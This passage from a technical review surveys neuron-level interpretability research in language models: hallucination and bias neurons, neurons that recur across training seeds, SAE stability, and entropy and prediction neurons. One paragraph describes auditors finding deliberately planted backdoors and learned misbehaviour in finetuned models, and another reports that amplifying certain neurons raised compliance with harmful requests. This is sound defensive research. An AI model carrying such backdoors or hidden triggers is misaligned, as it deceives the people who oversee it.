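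The classifiers identified false answers to trivia questions with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, while classifiers using equal numbers of random neurons reached 56 to 68 percent. They also beat the random neurons on biomedical questions in all six models. Results were more uneven on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, with accuracy of 96.7 percent in Llama-3.3-70B but only 43.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons reached 50.6. In Mistral-7B, the selected neurons reached 91.1 percent, but random neurons already reached 80.9.

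Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The average slope of this increase was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 made these behaviours more frequent by roughly 7 to 9 points.

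Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, which results in hallucination among other behaviours. This is plausible, but it would make "hallucination neurons" too narrow a name. Tripling the activations may instead partly damage the model, which could also make it worse at noticing false premises or refusing requests. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model outside its normal range, since compliance sometimes fell at intermediate factors. The causal claim therefore also needs a comparison with random neurons. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed neurons that predicted wrong answers in Gemma 3 4B, the effect on trivia accuracy was only slightly larger than when they suppressed random neurons.

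The neurons are selective enough to be useful predictors of hallucination in most of these tests. Scaling them changes behaviour, but the effect is not specific to hallucination. Gao and colleagues also found that the neurons predicted hallucinations in the models' base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the signal apparently arises in pretraining.

### Two ways to find neurons for social bias

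A neuron that fires on stereotyped text does not necessarily make the model's answers more stereotyped. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of selecting neurons, by their firing and by their effect, in three models and four languages.

For the first, they adapted the entropy score by replacing the languages with kinds of bias (such as gender, age and religion) and adding ordinary Wikipedia text as a neutral condition. For the second, they used a version of integrated gradients. They gave the model a sentence such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and measured the gap between the probabilities it gave to "Women" and "Men" in the blank. A neuron scored highly if raising its activation from zero to its actual value widened the gap.

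They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about two people in which the context does not give enough information to choose between them. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1\right)$$

If a model correctly answers "unknown" half the time and 80 percent of its other answers follow the stereotype, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

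| Model | No change | Entropy-selected neurons zeroed | Gradient-selected neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Gradient selection did better in every model. The effect carries over to new questions, since BBQ is a different dataset from the one used to find the neurons. But the two methods also used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the selection rule. The gradient method used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, while the entropy method compared stereotyped sentences with Wikipedia text, which differs from them in style and subject as well as bias. The entropy method could therefore select a neuron that responds to informal writing about women as a gender-bias neuron.

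The bias score is also a poor measure of whether zeroing the neurons affects only bias. A model that chose among the three answers at random would score zero, because half of its answers other than "unknown" would follow the stereotype. The fall to 0.07 in Llama could therefore mean that the model became fairer or that it became worse at answering questions. Measuring its accuracy on unrelated tasks and the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons would help distinguish these explanations. The gradient-selected neurons have a clear causal effect in Llama and a moderate one in the other models, but whether that effect is specific to bias remains uncertain.

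### Detecting, steering and auditing without labels

Neurons can be useful for a practical task even if their names are somewhat inaccurate. In the second part of their work on the neuron basis, Shone and Dunlap tested this in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each one most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron contributes to the output. Unlike a probe, this method required no labelled examples and no new component trained for the task.

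The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who already has good labels. The neurons are more attractive for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

Researchers can steer a model towards some behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. They usually derive this steering vector from contrasting examples or train it. A neuron's output vector is a ready-made candidate, because the model already adds it to the residual stream whenever the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

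Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Because finetuning starts from an existing model, an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with deliberately planted problems. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training data, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The comparisons suggested that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which would explain why descriptions of the original neurons remain useful. Accidental problems may be harder to find than planted ones, since an auditor will not know in advance whether any exist.

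## Neurons that recur across training seeds

A finetuned model's neurons have obvious counterparts in the original model, but neuron 500 in one model trained from scratch has no particular link to neuron 500 in another. Each training run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the layer computes. To find out whether two runs have learned the same neuron, researchers have to search for neurons that behave alike.

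Searching for neurons that recur across seeds is worthwhile because any neuron in a single model could be an accident of that run. If several independent runs all produce a neuron that fires on medical text, the neuron probably reflects something about the training data or the task. Recurrence also affects how useful it is to study neurons in detail, because if neurons have different functions in every run, researchers will have to start again with each new model.

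### Matching neurons between models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model with 98,304 MLP neurons. The versions had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. The researchers chose these favourable conditions to get a rough upper limit on how much recurrence to expect between models that differ more. Their method has four steps:

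1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens and record each neuron's activations.
2. Compute the correlation between each neuron in the first model and every neuron in the other four. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
3. Keep the highest correlation in each of the other models.
4. Subtract a baseline from each of these correlations and average the results.

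The baseline is necessary because the best of nearly 100,000 candidates may correlate fairly well with a neuron for uninteresting reasons. Gurnee and colleagues computed it by multiplying the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer's axes. The resulting mixtures contain the same information as the neurons. If a neuron matches a random mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the other model has the information but no particular neuron for it.

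The final score, called the excess correlation, is

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. For an invented neuron that fires on medical text, the numbers might be:

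| Other model | Best match among neurons | Best match among random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| c | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| d | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| e | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for random mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58. Another neuron might follow a broad pattern that much of its layer shares. If its best matches average 0.65 but random mixtures reach 0.45, its excess correlation is only 0.20.

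Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. They took these low figures as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour.

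A neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the best match in the most similar model scored only 0.105 higher, on average, than the best match in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in ways that suggest they respond to something specific. Before the nonlinearity, a typical non-universal neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve, while a universal neuron's are usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect if it stays off until a particular feature appears. Universal neurons also have large weights, which training penalised, so they probably contribute enough to the model's predictions to outweigh the penalty.

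Gurnee and colleagues sorted the neurons into families by inspecting many of them by hand, then writing several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token by whether it has some property, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains. Suppose the property is "the previous token contains a comma", which is true of 10 percent of tokens. If the neuron averages 3 on those tokens and 0 on the others, with variances of 0.5 and 0.1, its overall variance is 0.95. The average variance within the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.14, so the label explains 85 percent of the variation.

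| Family | Example | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Fires on "an", which may be a word or part of one, as in "anagram" | First two layers |
| Letter | Fires on a single letter and, more weakly, on tokens that start with it | A subclass of the single-token family |
| Previous token | Fires if the token before contained a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | Fires according to how far into the text the token is | First three layers |
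| Syntax | Fires on plurals | No particular layers |
| Context or meaning | Fires on medical text, or on places in Canada | Not specified |

Neurons that respond to a single token were the most common family. Of the 26 letters, 18 had a universal neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also used the neurons' weights to identify roles, such as raising or lowering the probability of a set of tokens.

Some of these neurons seem redundant because they detect a token's identity or position, which the model's embeddings already carry. Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons for the marker that opens a text. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may differ on rarer inputs, or the model may average several imperfect detectors to get a more reliable one. Because of duplicates, the number of distinct functions that recur may be smaller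 than the number of universal neurons. If one model has five neurons for a token and the others have one each, all five can pass the test for universality.

### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same score to follow five GPT2-small models through training. They looked at three checkpoints, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of roughly 400,000 steps, and used 5 million tokens. They compared one model with each of the others separately, so a neuron needed a match in only one other model to count as universal in that comparison. These are the average percentages of universal neurons:

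| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The threshold affects the share far more than the stage of training does. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share almost fivefold, so a figure such as "5 percent" depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

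More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90 percent in the last two layers, while neurons in some middle layers were less stable. Some neurons that lost the label may have changed very little, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to lose it.

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint is already a quarter of the way through training. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked at earlier stages. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron, without requiring a minimum correlation. For five sizes of Pythia model, they compared two seeds at several points in training:

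| Model | MLP neurons | Matches at step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 25,000 | Step 143,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 784 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The counts settle by about step 25,000, less than a fifth of the way through training. In the two largest models, they first rise well above their final level. An early match can therefore be temporary, just as many neurons in the training study by Quirke and colleagues detected German only for a while. The table also shows how much the count depends on the definition of a match. In Pythia-160M, 8.6 percent of neurons have a mutual best match, but only about 1.3 percent pass the stricter test of Gurnee and colleagues.

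### Whether universal neurons matter to the model

To test whether neurons that recur in every run are important, Nandan and colleagues set all of these universal neurons to zero. The model's predictions shifted substantially and its loss rose. Zeroing universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than zeroing those in any deeper layer.

As a control, they zeroed the non-universal neurons and report a minimal effect. They do not describe matching the two groups for size. If they zeroed every non-universal neuron, the model worked almost as well without about 94 percent of its MLP neurons, which is very hard to believe, so the control group may have been smaller than the description implies. They also compared the groups one layer at a time and found larger effects for universal neurons, so a difference in depth is unlikely to explain the result. Even so, the experiment is weak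 evidence on its own.

Dravid and colleagues used a better control. In Pythia-160M, they zeroed 2,672 neurons that had a match in GPT-2, about 7 percent of the total. For comparison, they zeroed five random samples of unmatched neurons, each with the same number of neurons and the same distribution across layers. Perplexity rose sharply when they zeroed the matched neurons and much less when they zeroed the others. Universal neurons are usually inactive, so their normal value is close to zero, and the damage probably does not come from removing a constant that later layers depend on.

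Recurring neurons probably matter more than average, at least in a small model, but recurrence may not be the reason. They also have larger weights, so removing them removes larger contributions to the residual stream, which could explain the difference. Comparing them with non-recurring neurons that have equally large weights would show whether recurrence indicates importance beyond the effect of weight size.

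### Larger models and other families

Training several large models that differ only in their seeds is expensive, so the seed comparisons cover only GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 410 million parameters. Dravid and colleagues extended the search to models of about 30 billion parameters by comparing models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). Because these families split text into tokens differently, the researchers aligned the activations by dividing the text only at boundaries that both models shared and averaging each neuron's activations within each piece.

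The number of matches $R$ grew with the average number of neurons $x$ in the two models according to a power law:

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, matching neurons are more numerous in larger models but make up a smaller share of all neurons. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share falls to about a fifth. The Pythia seed pairs followed the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.68 at the end of training. All of them were trained on the same data, so differences in data cannot explain the trend. Shuffling the text positions in one model left only 20 to 100 matches, which suggests that few of the real matches were due to chance.

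The matching neurons also became more specialised in larger models, with more of their strongest activations on code and mathematics. In a comparison of just two neurons, a Pythia-6.9B neuron with a match in OPT distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages with an F1 score of 0.98, while an unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09.

Qwen2.5 is the only one of these families with gated MLPs. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so a perfect counterpart could have a correlation of −1. If the researchers compared full activations, a search for the highest correlation would miss such neurons, and the count for Qwen2.5 would be too low.

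None of these studies matched MLP neurons in Llama, Gemma or Mistral models, or in mixture-of-experts models, so it is unclear how common recurring neurons are in many of the models researchers now study.

### Why most neurons have no close match

One explanation is that most neurons' firing patterns arise by chance in a particular training run. Another is that different runs learn much the same functions but divide them differently among neurons, so a search for one-to-one matches misses them.

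Suppose 10 percent of tokens are French, and one model has a neuron that is on for exactly those tokens. A second model has two neurons, each on for a different half of the French tokens. Their sum matches the first model's neuron perfectly, but each alone has a correlation of only 0.69 with it. With a baseline of 0.20, the excess correlation is 0.49, so the French neuron just misses the threshold. If the second model splits French among four neurons, the best correlation falls to 0.48.

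Mixing has a similar effect. Dravid and colleagues modelled each neuron's activation as one main feature plus interference from many others, and assumed that the interference is unrelated between models. If the main feature accounts for a share $p$ of the variance of a neuron in one model, and a share $q$ for its counterpart in the other, their result simplifies to

$$\text{correlation}=\sqrt{pq}$$

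If the same feature accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each neuron, their correlation is 0.6. With a baseline of 0.20, the pair fails the test, even though each model has a neuron that responds mainly to that feature. The pair would pass only if the feature accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance.

The activation statistics suggest that mixing is more important than splitting. The typical unmatched neuron's values before the nonlinearity look like a bell curve, as one would expect from a sum of many small influences. If the unmatched neurons were mostly clean pieces of a larger function, such as "French verbs", they should be off most of the time and occasionally fire strongly.

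Some differences between seeds may also reflect differences in what the models do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models' predictions differ between seeds. Predictions converged sharply early in training and then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions also agreed less on rare words than on common ones. Some neurons in small models may therefore have no counterpart because the other model lacks the function they perform.

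The figure of 1 to 5 percent is good evidence that most neurons' exact firing patterns are specific to one run, but it is a poor estimate of how much the models have in common. These studies matched only individual neurons, and matching groups of them would more directly test what the models share.

### Whether SAE units recur

If an SAE recovers the features a model uses, its units should not depend on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired the units of the two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7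 in each case.

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same Pythia layer with different seeds shared only 42 percent of their units. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the units in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these units had clear meanings, so any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. SAEs that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units.

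The 42 percent figure for SAEs is not directly comparable with the 1 to 5 percent for neurons, because both SAEs were trained on the same model, while the neuron studies compared separately trained models. A trained model's neurons are fixed, so they do not depend on a second training seed as SAE features do.

A fairer test is to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two separately trained models and compare the SAEs' units. For two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds, the median SAE unit had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. The SAEs had more units than the layers had neurons, which gave each unit more chances of a good match. Still, the result suggests that separately trained models have more in common than a comparison of individual neurons shows.

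Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. About 52 percent of units reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing the unstable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units to allow for how rarely those units fire.

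Although the unstable units differed from run to run, their directions together covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a unit for one of the confined features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has many pairs of axes, and different runs can produce different ones.

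This is an example of runs that learn the same content but divide it differently. It is only an analogy for MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis, while an SAE learns its own directions.

### Partly shared axes in the residual stream

The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, so one would not expect its individual coordinates to match between models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this expectation in 12 models from six families, including Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3. They studied residual-stream coordinates, so their results do not fill the gap in evidence on MLP neurons in those families.

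They ran pairs of models on 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate's value over the tokens of each sentence. They used some of the sentences to find each coordinate's best match in the other model, and the rest to measure the correlation between the two. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the test. Rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so if the axes are arbitrary, it should not change the result.

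The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is tiny, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. They also matched brain responses to language and linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, slightly better than rotated axes did. However, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

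The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, by an independent researcher, reports instead that the residual streams of two models with different seeds are related by a rotation statistically indistinguishable from a random one. The two results may still be compatible, because a less sensitive test could easily miss a difference as small as 0.02.

Most of the alignment comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam training algorithm may be responsible, and Elhage and colleagues suggested the same cause for the residual stream's extreme coordinates. Another possibility is that a residual coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons takes on their firing patterns, and some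 of those neurons recur across models. The shared axes would then be a weak by-product of universal neurons in the MLP layers. De Varda and colleagues leave testing this explanation to future work.

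## What neurons do to the output, read from their weights

A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so researchers can examine what the neuron adds to the residual stream without running any text through the model. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their study of universal neurons and found that neurons play several roles, such as promoting a set of related tokens or making the model less confident.

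### The direct effect on each token

The unembedding matrix has one row $w_t$ for each token $t$. The direct effect of neuron $i$ on that token's logit is

$$\Delta_t=\frac{a_i}{s}\,(w_t\cdot v_i)$$

where $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. Both $a_i$ and $s$ are the same for every token, so the dot products $w_t\cdot v_i$ show which tokens the neuron favours over others.

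One neuron in GPT-2 Large helps the model predict "an" instead of "a", a choice that depends on whether the following word will start with a vowel. Given a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent. With a lemon tree in the prompt, "a" was more likely. Researchers then reran the lemon prompt with activations copied from the apple prompt. Copying the activation of that one neuron, in the 32nd of the model's 36 layers, restored 50 percent of the difference between the logits for "an" and "a". Copying the activations of the whole MLP layer restored 49 percent.

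The neuron's output vector has a much larger dot product with "an" than with almost any other token. Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted "an" more often when the neuron fired more strongly. Some other neurons also promote "an", but less strongly. A single neuron can also promote several tokens. One in GPT-2 Large promotes both "though" and "however", so its activation is a poor guide to whether the model will predict "though".

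### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used the shape of a neuron's effects across the whole vocabulary to sort neurons automatically. Skew shows whether the extreme values lie mostly above or below the average. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation, and is 3 for a bell curve. These invented neurons act on a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

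| Type of neuron | Effect on logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In GPT2-medium, one prediction neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket, and a partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that do not. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belong to one of these three types.

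Prediction neurons become common about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. This pattern appeared in all five GPT2-medium models and was largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found the same pattern in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with the share of prediction neurons peaking about 85 percent of the way through.

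Some neurons promote years and others suppress them, yet the suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the suppression neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many imperfect neurons into one better estimate.

Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several prediction or suppression neurons were more accurate than any probe that used just one, and those that used groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model itself. This is only modest support, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better, and the probes made only a yes-or-no prediction while the model has to choose among all tokens.

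In a gated model, the same neuron can both promote and suppress a token. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive. The sign of a gated neuron's output vector is arbitrary, so skew alone cannot show which role the neuron usually has. Kurtosis does not depend on the sign, and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses it to analyse gated neurons.

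These neurons also appear in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports most of them in the final layers, which run only once. In one looped model, Ouro, some are inside the repeated block, so the early layers of the next pass have to convert the residual stream back from something close to a token prediction.

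### Entropy neurons

Because training penalises large weights, Gurnee and colleagues expected the neurons with the largest weights to be important, and examined them in GPT2-medium. Most were uninteresting, but one in the last layer had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its direct effects on the logits varied less between tokens than those of any other neuron. It was unclear what this neuron was for, because a neuron in the last layer can affect only the output.

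The explanation is that the neuron changes $s$, which the usual calculation of direct effects treats as fixed:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores.
2. This makes the residual stream longer. If its length was 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}\approx 20$.
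3. The final normalisation divides the stream by a number roughly proportional to its length. Everything that was already in the stream ends up half as large as it would have been.
4. The logits are therefore half as large too.

Suppose there are three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The top token has a probability of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^2+e^0}\approx 0.87$$

After halving, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the top token's probability is 0.67. The order of the tokens is the same, but the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Gurnee and colleagues called the neuron an entropy neuron.

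Fixing the neuron's activation at increasingly high values sharply raised both $s$ and the entropy, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Twenty random neurons from the last two layers had much smaller effects. Another neuron, one layer earlier, has an output vector pointing in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and lowers the entropy. But forcing a neuron to high values does not show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text, and raising the activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

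Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, provided better evidence that entropy neurons work mainly through the normalisation. They mean-ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, then repeated the ablation with the normalisation term $s$ held at its original value. Holding $s$ fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the ablation's effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

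They also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to nothing. This is surprising, because the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a model that has to distinguish 50,257 tokens could presumably use all of them. Training has apparently left a few directions free for adjusting the length of the residual stream vector.

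The results were similar in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The last two have gated MLPs, so the mechanism is not limited to ungated ones. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating a distinct group of last-layer neurons changed the entropy substantially but rarely changed which token the model ranked first.

On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially important in repeated text, where models tend to be very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy. This lowered the entropy by up to 70 percent.

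### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as well as older models. They tested whether these neurons affect how readily a model copies false information from its prompt. For example, a prompt might state that Paris is the capital of Italy and then give the start of the same sentence for the model to complete.

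Mean-ablating the 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 slightly increased copying. When the model had originally given its learned answer, it switched to the false one in 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent after ablating random neurons. The effect was clearer when the model had originally given neither answer: it switched to the false one in 2.5 percent of those cases, compared with 0.3 percent for random neurons. The entropy neurons seem to reduce copying, but they rarely determine the answer.

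Tighidet and colleagues also found that the neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B had smaller output vectors than other neurons. A small output vector can lengthen the residual stream substantially only if the neuron's activation is large. It is therefore uncertain whether these neurons work the same way as those in GPT-2, although both write to directions that the unembedding ignores.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes how confident the model is. If entropy neurons control confidence, they might explain this change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change. Comparing weights is not enough to support that conclusion, because the same neuron could fire more often after post-training,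 which would show only in its activations.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that move the output towards or away from this distribution. They called them token-frequency neurons. If $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training data, such a neuron changes the token's logit by roughly

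$$\Delta_t=c\,\big(\log p_t-\overline{\log p}\big)$$

where the bar denotes the average over all tokens, and $c$ depends on the neuron's activation. Suppose one word is 10,000 times as common as another. If $c$ is −0.1, the odds of the common word relative to the rare one fall to $10{,}000^{-0.1}$, or about 40 percent, of what they were.

To find neurons in Pythia 410M that act through token frequency, researchers ablated each last-layer neuron and then cancelled the part of the resulting change in output that followed token frequency. If this removed much of the effect on the loss, the neuron had been working largely through frequency. One of these neurons suppresses common tokens, which brings the model's output closer to the general token distribution because the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

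They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Follow-up work has examined neurons that have an unusually large effect on predicting rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that these neurons develop in distinct phases during training, and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) studies them in several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2. All the models named in this work use the older, ungated MLP layers.

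### Neurons that switch off attention heads

An attention layer has several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens in proportion to its attention weights. These weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their attention on BOS, the marker at the beginning of the text. In GPT2-medium, the median head copies a vector from BOS that is about 19 times smaller than those it copies from other tokens on average, so attending to BOS nearly switches the head off.

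A neuron in an earlier layer can cause this. A head computes a score for each token and converts the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities. If BOS has half the attention and a neuron raises its score by 3, its share becomes

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+1}\approx 0.95$$

The other tokens now share 5 percent of the attention instead of 50, so what the head copies from them shrinks to a tenth.

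Gurnee and colleagues searched the weights of GPT2-medium for neurons whose output vectors would raise an attention head's score for the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). They then removed one such neuron's contribution from the input of a single head and changed nothing else. The head paid less attention to BOS and its output grew. This is good evidence that the neuron can turn that head down, and they give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off. They measured the effect on the heads but not on the model's predictions, so it is less clear how much these neurons matter.

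Larger and newer models also attend heavily to BOS. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a finding that BOS receives almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama-3 405B. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing any single head that attends mostly to BOS barely affected scores on a knowledge test in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Neither result shows whether MLP neurons control the attention heads.

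### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron that is not firing has an activation of exactly zero. Many neurons never fired on a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In the largest model, these "dead" neurons made up over 70 percent of some layers and were all in roughly the first half of the model. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

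Many of the other neurons in early layers detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its firing and it fired at least 95 percent of the time on those tokens. The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not.

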